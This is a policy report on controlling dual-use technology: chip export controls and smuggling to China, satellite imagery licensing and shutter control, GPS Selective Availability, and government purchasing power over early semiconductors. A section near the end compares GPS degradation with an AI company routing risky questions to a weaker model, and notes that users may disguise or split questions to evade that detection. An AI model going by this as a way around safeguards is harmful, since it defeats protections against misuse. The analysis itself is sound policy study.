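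*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 officials were still considering H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia had stopped making them. The company told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approving very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

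Other chips reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His prepared statement denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to firms that diverted them to China (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

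The most prominent inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that investigators suspect of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected its premises. The investigation became a criminal one, and the Justice Department took it over. Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore has had its own inquiry since February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases.

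Journalists have challenged parts of this account. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also accused the department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Senators from both parties asked Huang about the sales and an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

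Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without smuggling any, because no chip enters China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both smuggling and renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the final user belongs to an American company. The Commerce Department usually writes such rules, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one.

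### The annual defence bill

Congress is considering three further measures. It may attach them to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century and which the president would find hard to veto. Faisal describes their main provisions:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
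- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

When lawmakers moved in July to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple passing at as much as 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal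 has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

Tracking would help with a problem that has existed since the 1990s, when inspectors had to visit computers one at a time and China often refused them access. Nvidia has said that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install monitoring software, which could support American audits. Tracking does little about remote access, because a tracker can show that a chip has moved but not whose model is running on it.

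### Whether the rules slow China or build its industry

The effect of the export controls on Chinese computing capacity is hard to measure, because it depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and how many they smuggled. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15 per cent. The gap is consistent with effective controls, but American companies had also invested far more, and Epoch's list covered only a fraction of the world's machines.

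The controls probably restrict Chinese companies, though the evidence is indirect. These companies would have little reason to accept the cost and legal risk of smuggling chips or renting them remotely if they could buy enough good ones at home. Smuggling and remote rental also show that companies can get around the controls.

In a CEPA article, James Lewis says he thinks the United States is repeating with AI chips the mistake it made with MTOPS. He writes that it hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind in chips, but buyers combined slower chips, and the thresholds kept going out of date. He says the controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world in production, and he expects the AI chip controls to strengthen that industry further.

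The ranking covers chip production of all kinds, so it reveals little about the most advanced chips. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, years before the AI chip rules, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. The controls may still have sped up that investment by giving Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they would otherwise have ignored.

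Supporters of tighter controls, including IFP, blame the failures on gaps that officials left open for too long, such as those that allowed sales of the H800 and H20. They can also point to a difference from the 1990s, when a buyer could build a cluster from office computers made by many companies. Today's advanced AI chips depend on manufacturing machines from very few suppliers, and only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The machines are a chokepoint because there are few enough suppliers for governments to control their sale. If China cannot get them, its demand for domestic chips may grow much faster than its factories' output.

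That argument depends on other governments because the key suppliers are Dutch and Japanese. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, accepts that the United States sometimes has to act alone, but argues from history and economics that controls by one country eventually become ineffective and counterproductive. He wants the producer countries to impose controls together. The MATCH Act would press those countries to do so within 150 days, at some cost to ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

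## Licences for commercial satellites

The US government uses operating licences to regulate American companies that photograph the Earth from space, and these licences still bind the companies after launch. It regulates them this way because they keep their satellites and sell only the pictures, whereas companies that export computers or chips hand over the equipment itself. The best-known licence condition is "shutter control", which lets the government make a company stop taking or selling pictures of a particular area.

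### The 1992 Act and the 1994 directive

The first imaging satellites belonged to governments. Merten (2025), in *The Commercial-National Security Dilemma*, writes that American lawmakers opened the field to private companies in 1984, but with strict rules that put national security first. By 1992 France was selling images with 10-metre resolution, and Russia had begun selling photographs with 2-metre resolution from its military satellites. That year Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which made it easier for private companies to get licences.

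The Commerce Department issues these licences through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Under the Act, a company must operate in a way that protects national security, tell the government its satellite's orbit and capabilities, and dispose of the satellite acceptably at the end of its life. It must also offer every government the raw images of that government's own territory.

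President Clinton's directive of March 1994 added conditions. Companies had to keep a year's record of where they had pointed their satellites, let officials see it, and get approval to change a satellite's capabilities. The directive split the decision on shutter control between three departments. The Secretary of Defense judged whether pictures of an area would endanger national security, and the Secretary of State judged whether they would harm foreign policy or break international obligations. The Secretary of Commerce then issued the order.

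*Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article, argues that shutter control largely avoids the free-speech problem because it restricts satellite operators rather than news publishers. No court has tested that view because the government has never formally used shutter control.

### What a satellite can see

An image's resolution is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. Halving that width puts four times as many pixels on the same object. The table uses a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide.

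| Resolution | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2 | Roads, runways, large buildings, ships and big aircraft. A car is a smudge. |
| 50 centimetres | 32 | Cars as distinct from lorries, and the general type of an aircraft |
| 25 centimetres | 130 | Vans as distinct from cars, road markings and manhole covers. A person is a few pixels and has no face. |

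The US government loosened its limits on image resolution in steps. In 1994 it licensed Ikonos, a satellite with 1-metre resolution, which was launched in 1999. In 2000 it licensed satellites with half-metre resolution. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, had a resolution of 41 centimetres, but its owner had to degrade the images to 50 centimetres for everyone except the US government and customers the government approved. In June 2014 the Commerce Department allowed DigitalGlobe, then the leading American satellite imagery company, to sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres. DigitalGlobe's next satellite, launched that August, had a resolution of 31 centimetres.

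Limits on image resolution do not restrict how often a satellite can photograph the same place. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, runs more than two hundred satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Many of its pictures are far less sharp than DigitalGlobe's, but a daily series shows when a ship left port or a building collapsed. A resolution limit therefore covers only part of what makes images useful to an army, much as limits on chip speed did not cover memory.

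Congress made a special rule for Israel in a 1996 defence act, which barred American companies from collecting or selling images of the country more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres and also applied it to the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights.

The law required officials to follow the foreign market, but they did so slowly. The European company Airbus was selling half-metre images of the area from about 2012, while the American limit stayed at 2 metres. For about eight years, the rule's main effect was to protect Airbus from American competition. Two archaeologists at Oxford, Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, who used satellite images to monitor threatened sites, documented the mismatch and pressed for a change. NOAA moved the limit to 40 centimetres in July 2020.

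### The 2020 rules

NOAA rewrote its licensing rules in the same year and built foreign availability into them. It now sorts satellites by who else can supply substantially the same images:

- **Tier 1:** A foreign company or another source without an American licence already offers them. The licence has only basic conditions, and shutter control does not apply.
- **Tier 2:** Only other American licence-holders offer them. Shutter control applies.
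- **Tier 3:** Nobody else offers them. Shutter control applies, and the government can add temporary limits for up to three years.

The encryption export rules of the 1990s had no such test. According to CJR, the 2020 changes allowed restrictions only over the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

In August 2023 NOAA removed 39 conditions from existing licences. Many had restricted newer products, such as pictures of other objects in orbit and sharp radar images, which a satellite can take at night and through cloud. Umbra, a Californian radar company, soon began offering images with 16-centimetre resolution.

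Merten considers the current system a blueprint for other dual-use technologies, including AI, because it serves both commercial competitiveness and national security. *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), a report by a commission of the Washington think tank CSIS, makes an earlier argument for the same conclusion. It reasoned that a larger American share of the imagery market would make shutter control more effective in a crisis, because Washington can influence American companies in ways it cannot influence foreign ones. On that argument, regulating the industry lightly in peacetime makes it easier for the government to restrict imagery during a war.

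### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon could have asked for a shutter-control order, but its mapping agency instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the war zone from the satellite's owner, Space Imaging. The agency paid $1.91 million for the first month, renewed the deal for a second and let it lapse in December.

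Critics called the government's purchase of Space Imaging's whole output for the area "chequebook shutter control". It was cheap by the standards of a war, gave the company no reason to complain, and spared the government from having to justify a restriction that news organisations might have challenged in court. However, the method depended on having a single seller. Several American companies and a growing number of foreign ones now take pictures of the same places, so a government would have to buy from all of them, and some would refuse.

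### Cutting off Ukraine

The US government can also withhold images it has already bought. Maxar, which had absorbed DigitalGlobe, ran an online service under a contract with the government, which used it to share commercial images with allies, including Ukraine. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence and military aid to Ukraine, the government suspended Ukraine's accounts. Access returned within days, once Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal.

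The government acted as a customer deciding who could use its subscription, not as the regulator of Maxar's operating licence, and Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere. But other countries learned from the episode how much they relied on American goodwill. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) then saw more interest from foreign governments in owning their own satellite systems.

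### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases around the Gulf. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* said that no government had required the change and that it was "Planet's decision".

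The next step did come at the government's request. On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. In the email, which CJR obtained, Planet said the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

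Vantor, however, said that the US government had not contacted it, according to Shakil's Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). The company was limiting who could order or buy pictures of parts of the Middle East, but under its own policy, which was several years old. Either Planet was wrong that the request had gone to every provider, or Vantor was using a narrow definition of contact. The Pentagon declined to comment.

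Planet first withheld images on its own initiative and later at the government's request, while Vantor maintains that it made its own decisions throughout. The government did not invoke shutter control, possibly in part because the 2020 rules give it no such power over first-tier satellites. A request also avoids the limits on area and duration that apply to a formal order, and CJR calls the scope and length of the 2026 restrictions unprecedented.

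A company that depends on government contracts may find a government request hard to refuse. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), found that some operators got up to 59 per cent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies. It also found gaps in the available imagery well outside the war zone, over Crete, Cyprus, South Sudan and an air base in California.

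It is unclear whether withholding the pictures protected anyone. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from an American company, though some specialists thought Iran might be getting them through other countries. Planet's daily coverage would have helped Iran see what its missiles had hit. Iran had its own satellite images, however, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying it with more. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the federal Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped showing.

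The length of the hold is harder to defend than the first delay. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that adversaries should not get commercial images for targeting, but told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". Lair guessed that the government was more worried about embarrassment. Early in the war, satellite images had helped reporters show that American forces had probably hit an Iranian school, and that damage to American bases was worse than officials had admitted.

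Even that information got out in May, when the *Washington Post* documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how the reporters started from 128 images released by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against pictures from a European civilian satellite programme. The work was slower and less precise than it would have been with Planet's images. Journalists and aid groups with less money than a newspaper lost more, since they could seldom pay for alternatives.

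*250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that Planet reopened about 250,000 of the withheld images at the start of July. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the no-go zones had shrunk significantly. In late November, Militarnyi still described Planet's restoration of access as partial. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Such a plan could turn some of this informal influence into written rules.

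### Communications satellites as munitions

Communications satellites, which relay telephone calls, television and data, raised a different worry, that American companies might teach China about rockets while hiring it to launch their satellites. The government dealt with this through export licences, which the State and Commerce departments fought over the right to issue. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* recounts that until 1992 the State Department controlled all satellites as munitions, though no other country treated communications satellites that way. Some then moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, and President Clinton moved the rest in 1996.

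Two Chinese launch failures led to the reversal of this change. In January 1995 a Long March rocket failed with a satellite built by Hughes, and in February 1996 another failed with one built by Loral. Insurers wanted to know why, so the manufacturers worked with the Chinese to analyse the failures. The Commerce Department considered the transfer of technical information covered by an existing licence, but a congressional review concluded that the companies had needed State Department licences and did not have them. Help with a satellite launcher could also improve a ballistic missile, because the two share much of their technology.

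In 1998 Congress returned all satellites and related technology to the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle charges over the transfer of technical data to China. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million to settle similar charges.

The law covered sales to allies as well as to China. CSIS describes an American supplier that wanted to bid to supply $50 million of electronic modules for European satellites. Its licence took so long that the European builder bought from European and Japanese firms instead. Another company waited almost a year for permission to ship a ground station to a NATO ally, and a major Canadian operator told American manufacturers it would stop buying from them. European companies began to advertise satellites that China could launch because they contained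 no American parts controlled as munitions.

These cases show that the rules led to some lost sales, but the total is disputed. According to CSIS, foreign suppliers provided 19 per cent of the spacecraft, satellites and satellite parts used in the United States in 1998, 49 per cent in 1999, 71 per cent in 2000 and a little over 46 per cent in 2001.

The jump may have come too early for the rules to have caused it. A large satellite usually takes two or three years to build, so customers had probably ordered many of those delivered in 1999 before Congress acted. A few expensive satellites can also change the figure sharply from one year to the next, and imports are at best an indirect measure of what American firms lost abroad. CSIS itself lists exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy as other causes, and says the industry already had too many factories. James Lewis, who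 directed the study, later criticised the controls on encryption and AI chips on similar grounds. The rules probably made an existing decline worse, but the evidence does not show by how much.

The law's benefit is also hard to measure. The law probably stopped American engineers from helping China diagnose problems with its rockets, but China kept improving them. CSIS judged that only a very small set of American satellite technologies was still unique enough to be worth restricting, yet the munitions list put the same restrictions on routine parts.

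Reversing the decision took 15 years because Congress had written it into law, so officials could not undo it by amending a rule. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites did not need munitions controls, and in January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to remove them from those controls. The Commerce Department took over licensing for most of them in November 2014. The ban on exporting them to China, or sending them there for launch, stayed in place.

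## The deliberately degraded civilian GPS signal

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of satellites that lets a receiver work out where it is. This report includes GPS because most of its users came to be private, and private companies made their receivers. Because the government still ran the satellites, it could make the civilian signal less accurate, and it did so for most of the 1990s under a policy called Selective Availability. Limits on the sharpness of satellite images had a similar purpose, but they required private companies to degrade their own images.

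### Finding a position from travel times

Each satellite continuously broadcasts a coded radio signal, along with the time and details of its orbit. A receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it lines up with the incoming one. The shift is the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

Three such distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. Because it isn't, the receiver uses a fourth satellite to solve for its clock error as well. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by about 300 metres, because the signal travels at the speed of light.

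The satellites carried a civilian code and a more precise military one. The civilian code repeats every thousandth of a second and has about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can quickly try them all. The military code repeats once a week and has about 6 trillion possible alignments, so many military receivers found the civilian signal first and used it to locate the military one.

Engineers had expected the civilian code to be accurate to 100 metres at best. Tests in the 1970s put it at 20 to 30 metres, according to Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House. The Pentagon feared that an enemy could guide weapons with a signal that accurate, so it developed Selective Availability, which added two kinds of error. The satellites' clocks ran slightly unevenly, which made receivers miscalculate the signals' travel times,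 and the satellites broadcast slightly false information about their orbits. Both errors followed a secret pattern, so a military receiver with the right keys could calculate and remove them.

| Receiver | Horizontal error under Selective Availability | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, alone | 100 metres | About 10 metres in 2000, 3 to 5 metres today |
| Civilian, with corrections from a ground station | 1 to 7 metres | 1 to 7 metres |
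| Military | 16 to 22 metres | Not affected by the change |

Sources differ on the accuracy of the military signal. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) gives 16.4 metres, while Pace and colleagues give 22. Official figures like these were cautious, and real receivers were often more accurate.

### Subtracting the error

Civilians who used corrections from ground stations got more accurate positions than soldiers did. This technique, called differential correction, works because receivers near one another have almost the same errors.

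Suppose surveyors have measured a station's position exactly. The station uses that position and the satellite's broadcast orbit to calculate that the satellite should be 21,000,000 metres away. The signal's travel time gives a distance of 21,000,080 metres. The error is therefore 80 metres, and the station broadcasts that figure by radio.

A boat a few kilometres away measures 21,004,082 metres to the same satellite. Its receiver subtracts 80 and gets 21,004,002 metres. If the right answer is 21,004,000 metres, the correction has cut the boat's error from 82 metres to 2. The receiver does the same for every satellite it is using and then calculates its position. (The example leaves out the receivers' own clock errors, which they solve for separately.)

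The station needed no military keys to calculate corrections, only its own position. It had to send new corrections often because the timing errors kept changing. The corrections also became less accurate farther from the station, where the false orbit data had a different effect. Operators overcame this second problem by linking many stations and calculating separate corrections for each satellite's orbit.

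The Pentagon also encrypted the military code, and this largely worked. A receiver without the keys cannot generate a matching copy of the code, so it cannot measure the signal's travel time, even if its exact position is known. Selective Availability, by contrast, gave civilians a complete signal containing an error that anyone at a surveyed point could measure.

Encryption had its own drawbacks. Military receivers were expensive, and people had to distribute the keys by hand.

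### From a Korean airliner to the Gulf War

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had drifted off course into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS once it was working. The Pentagon had considered civilian needs since 1973 and had announced a policy of civilian access in 1981, though many histories date civilian GPS from the White House announcement. Brian Weeden, in a 2025 paper for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, found no record of an order that changed the programme. The announcement mattered more as a public promise that officials later cited in arguments with the military.

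Selective Availability began on 25 March 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and American forces prepared to fight in a desert with few landmarks and far too few military receivers. Porteous and Kaplan report that only 550 of one early portable model were available. Troops used commercial receivers instead, including a $3,000 model made for boating and hiking. Some reportedly asked their parents to send them a receiver, then taped it to their vehicle.

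According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the Pentagon set the Selective Availability error to zero in September 1990 and did not restore it until 1 July 1991, after the fighting had ended. This contradicts Porteous and Kaplan, who write that the policy degraded these receivers during the war. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the shortage of military receivers as the reason for removing the error. American troops needed the civilian signal, so the United States suspended the policy during the first war in which it might have hindered an enemy.

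### One department undoing another's work

The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, wanted pilots to navigate by GPS, but the civilian signal was not accurate enough. In 1995 it awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System, a network of ground stations that would measure the errors across the country and send corrections to aircraft by satellite. The Transportation Department was now paying to remove errors that the Defense Department inserted deliberately. The Pentagon regarded the new system as a threat to national security. The Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were also setting up radio beacons that sent similar corrections to ships.

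Pentagon officials argued that Selective Availability was still useful. They told the National Research Council's committee that an enemy was more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal, because correcting it took more effort and skill. They also thought American forces could jam or destroy local correction stations.

The National Research Council committee disagreed. A station was cheap, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. Anyone capable of building GPS-guided weapons could set one up. Russia was also completing GLONASS, a similar system with no deliberate errors. The committee recommended setting Selective Availability to zero immediately and removing it permanently after three years.

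Pace and colleagues also thought the policy had little long-term value, but they wanted to keep it until the military had shown that it could block GPS and correction signals in a war zone. Their own analysis of enemy weapons suggests that the delay would give little protection. GPS guidance could make a Scud missile 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, but the degraded signal already provided most of that improvement. Selective Availability made more difference to cruise missiles aimed at small, hardened targets, although an enemy using differential corrections would have a good chance of hitting those anyway.

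Estimates of the commercial cost were also uncertain. Consultants working for the National Research Council forecast that sales of GPS equipment between 1994 and 2004 would total $42 billion with Selective Availability and $64 billion without it. Pace and colleagues doubted that the effect was so clear, because falling prices drove the market more than accuracy did.

President Clinton settled the dispute in March 1996 with a directive, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The government would end Selective Availability within ten years, and from 2000 the president would review its use each year. In the meantime, the Pentagon had to find ways to deny GPS to enemies without unduly disrupting civilian use. The directive also put the two departments jointly in charge of a board to manage the system.

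### The switch-off in May 2000

Clinton ended the policy at the first annual review. On 1 May 2000, he announced that the errors would stop at midnight and that civilian receivers would become up to ten times more accurate (Clinton 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*).

Secret memos since released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) give the reasoning. Defence Secretary William Cohen had concluded that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", which the benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed. White House staff acknowledged some risk, but noted that enemy GPS-guided weapons had not appeared as expected and that the military could now block GPS in a single region. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to keep the ability to turn the errors back on.

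The timing led to speculation. Aviation Today's *the real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) collected several theories from the internet, including a plan to undercut Galileo, Europe's proposed satellite navigation system, and an attempt to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign. The memos show that Clinton's advisers hoped the decision would discourage Europe from building Galileo, which partly confirms the first theory.

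Europe built Galileo despite American efforts to stop it, and Weeden finds that those efforts only strengthened support for the system. Pace and colleagues had observed in 1995 that foreign users worried mainly about the US military's control of GPS, and a more accurate signal did not change that control.

The Pentagon never used its reserve power to degrade the signal. In 2007 James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who chaired a GPS advisory board, could not imagine a situation in which Selective Availability would be credible, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

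### Local jamming and a separate military signal

Jamming, which drowns out a signal with radio noise, replaced deliberate degradation. A jammer can deny GPS to an enemy in one area while the rest of the world keeps full accuracy. It also defeats differential correction, because a correction is useless to a receiver that can't pick up the satellites.

Jamming the civilian signal could also hamper American forces. The civilian and military codes shared a center frequency, so a powerful jammer aimed at the civilian code might interfere with the military one. Military receivers that relied on the civilian signal to find the military one would have trouble starting up. The National Research Council had urged the Pentagon to buy receivers that could find the military code directly.

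The longer-term solution was M-code, a new military signal that puts most of its power on either side of the central frequency. American forces can then jam the civilian signal in the middle while still using M-code. The ground control system designed to manage M-code had cost $6.3 billion by the time the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026.

### The costs that came later

This arrangement left civilian users exposed, which Weeden traces to policy decisions of the 1990s and 2000s. The United States, Europe and other operators placed their civilian signals close together in frequency, so that one receiver could use all of them, and kept their military signals apart. This lets phones find their position faster and more accurately, but it also lets an attacker jam every civilian signal at once. The Pentagon had little incentive to make those signals harder to jam because it wanted to be able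 to jam them itself. American export controls also restrict sales of receivers built to resist jamming and spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver report the wrong position.

Weeden thinks officials assumed that only the United States would be able to deny satellite navigation to others on a large scale. By 2024, attacks on navigation signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. Restoring the old deliberate errors would not stop these attacks, because jammers work equally well against accurate and degraded signals. The disruption comes from the way governments designed the replacement for those errors, and from the wars in those regions.

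Europe also found a weakness in the American plan and proposed to put Galileo's protected signal on the same frequencies as M-code, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, asked several European defence ministers to help change the proposal, but they had no say over Galileo. The two sides agreed in 2004 to move the European signal.

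### Failure or useful delay

The National Research Council called continued reliance on Selective Availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail". In one sense it had already failed, because by 1995 commercial services offered accuracy close to a metre in most populated parts of the world. The people left with 100-metre errors were mainly hikers, small-boat owners and others who had no reason to pay for corrections. Weak export encryption similarly affected mostly people who did not look for anything better.

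Porteous and Kaplan reject the word "failure" for the policy. In their view, the government legitimately feared a new technology, and the restriction gave it time to develop jamming and M-code. They see the policy's short life as a good sign because officials were working on a replacement while the policy was in force.

The dates partly support them. In 1995 the National Research Council found the military's means of blocking GPS inadequate, and by 2000 the Pentagon had demonstrated that it could block the signal regionally. But M-code, the other part of the replacement for Selective Availability, was not ready. When officials announced the switch-off, they expected the first modernised satellite to launch in 2003.

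It is less clear that the delay kept anything from an enemy. The weapons officials feared did not appear, which could mean the policy deterred hostile countries from building them, or that few of those countries could have built them anyway. The RAND analysis supports the second explanation, since the degraded signal was accurate enough for most of what such countries might have attempted. Selective Availability was probably a reasonable precaution in 1990, but the case for keeping it after 1995 was weak.

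### Comparison with weakened AI answers

Porteous and Kaplan draw a lesson for AI companies from Selective Availability. Anthropic's Fable model sends certain risky questions, such as requests for working ransomware or for ways to produce a pathogen, to a less capable model, so the public again gets a worse service while the full capability still exists. They think such restrictions may be useful for now, but that targeted denial, which means checking who customers are, refusing known bad actors and monitoring use, will last longer.

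An important weakness in the technical comparison is that differential correction has no equivalent for weaker models. It worked because nearby receivers all had the same error, which could be measured at a surveyed point. Someone who gets a poor answer from a weaker model has no such reference point, so they cannot recover what the stronger model would have written. In this respect, sending a question to a weaker model is closer to encrypting the military code, because the user never receives the better output.

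The AI safeguard has a different weakness, because the company has to recognise a dangerous question before it can divert it, and a user may disguise the question or split it into parts that look harmless. Selective Availability applied to every civilian receiver all the time, so it had no detection step for a user to trick. AI users can also switch to another developer's model, as GPS users could switch to GLONASS. Porteous and Kaplan themselves count more than a dozen AI developers not far behind the leaders.

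Diverting only some questions is also much narrower than degrading a signal worldwide. Most users lose nothing, though a biologist with a legitimate question may lose a good deal. The safeguard therefore already goes part of the way towards the targeted denial that Porteous and Kaplan recommend.

Their point about replacements is more convincing. The Pentagon had a deadline, an order to find alternatives and money to build them. Porteous and Kaplan complain that research into more durable AI controls, such as verifying what computers are used for, gets the budget of "a side project". But even with more money, AI companies would lack an advantage the Pentagon had. A jammer affects everyone in an area, so its operator does not need to know who they are. An AI company has to pick out a dangerous customer among millions, and that customer can lie or use someone else's account.

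## The government as customer and funder

The Pentagon could degrade the GPS signal because it owned the satellites. When a company owns the technology, the government can still pay for it and attach conditions to the money. Companies and scientists are free to refuse contracts and grants, so officials can usually set these conditions without asking Congress for new powers.

A supplier will normally accept a condition if refusing would cost more than complying. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year in profit from sales to the government, and a new condition would cost it $3 million in extra work and lost private customers. The firm has good reason to agree, but if it earned only $1 million from the government, it would do better to refuse. The government's influence therefore depends on its share of the supplier's sales and on how easily the supplier could replace those sales. It also depends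 on whether the government can buy elsewhere, because a threat to stop buying is hardly credible if nobody else sells the product.

Research funding works in much the same way. A laboratory that depends on federal grants will follow rules that a company with its own investors can ignore.

The US government bought too few Clipper telephones to create a market for them, but it could buy all the high-resolution commercial satellite images of Afghanistan because only one company sold them. Computer chips are a more complete example because the government was almost the only customer at first and later became a minor one.

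### Transistors and integrated circuits

In December 1947 physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor, a small solid device that could amplify a signal and replace the hot, fragile vacuum tube. AT&T had paid for the work. Bell Labs showed the device to military officers on 23 June 1948, a week before announcing it to the public. Its managers worried that the officers would want to classify it, but the officers did not.

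The armed services influenced the transistor by paying for it. They funded part of Bell's later research, helped several companies set up production lines, and bought devices that were too expensive for most civilian uses. They wanted transistors that could survive heat and rough handling, which favoured silicon over germanium, the material in the earliest ones. Texas Instruments began selling silicon transistors in 1954, largely to the military. AT&T taught the technology to other companies, including foreign ones, for an advance payment of $25,000.

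The integrated circuit, which puts several transistors on one piece of silicon, followed a similar path. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed it in 1958 and 1959, mostly with their own money. The first large orders came from the Air Force, for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile, and from NASA, for the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), counting space work as defence. The last column is production multiplied by the defence share.

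| Year | US production ($ million) | Average price | Defence share | Defence purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 16 | $31.60 | 94% | 15 |
| 1964 | 41 | $18.50 | 85% | 35 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
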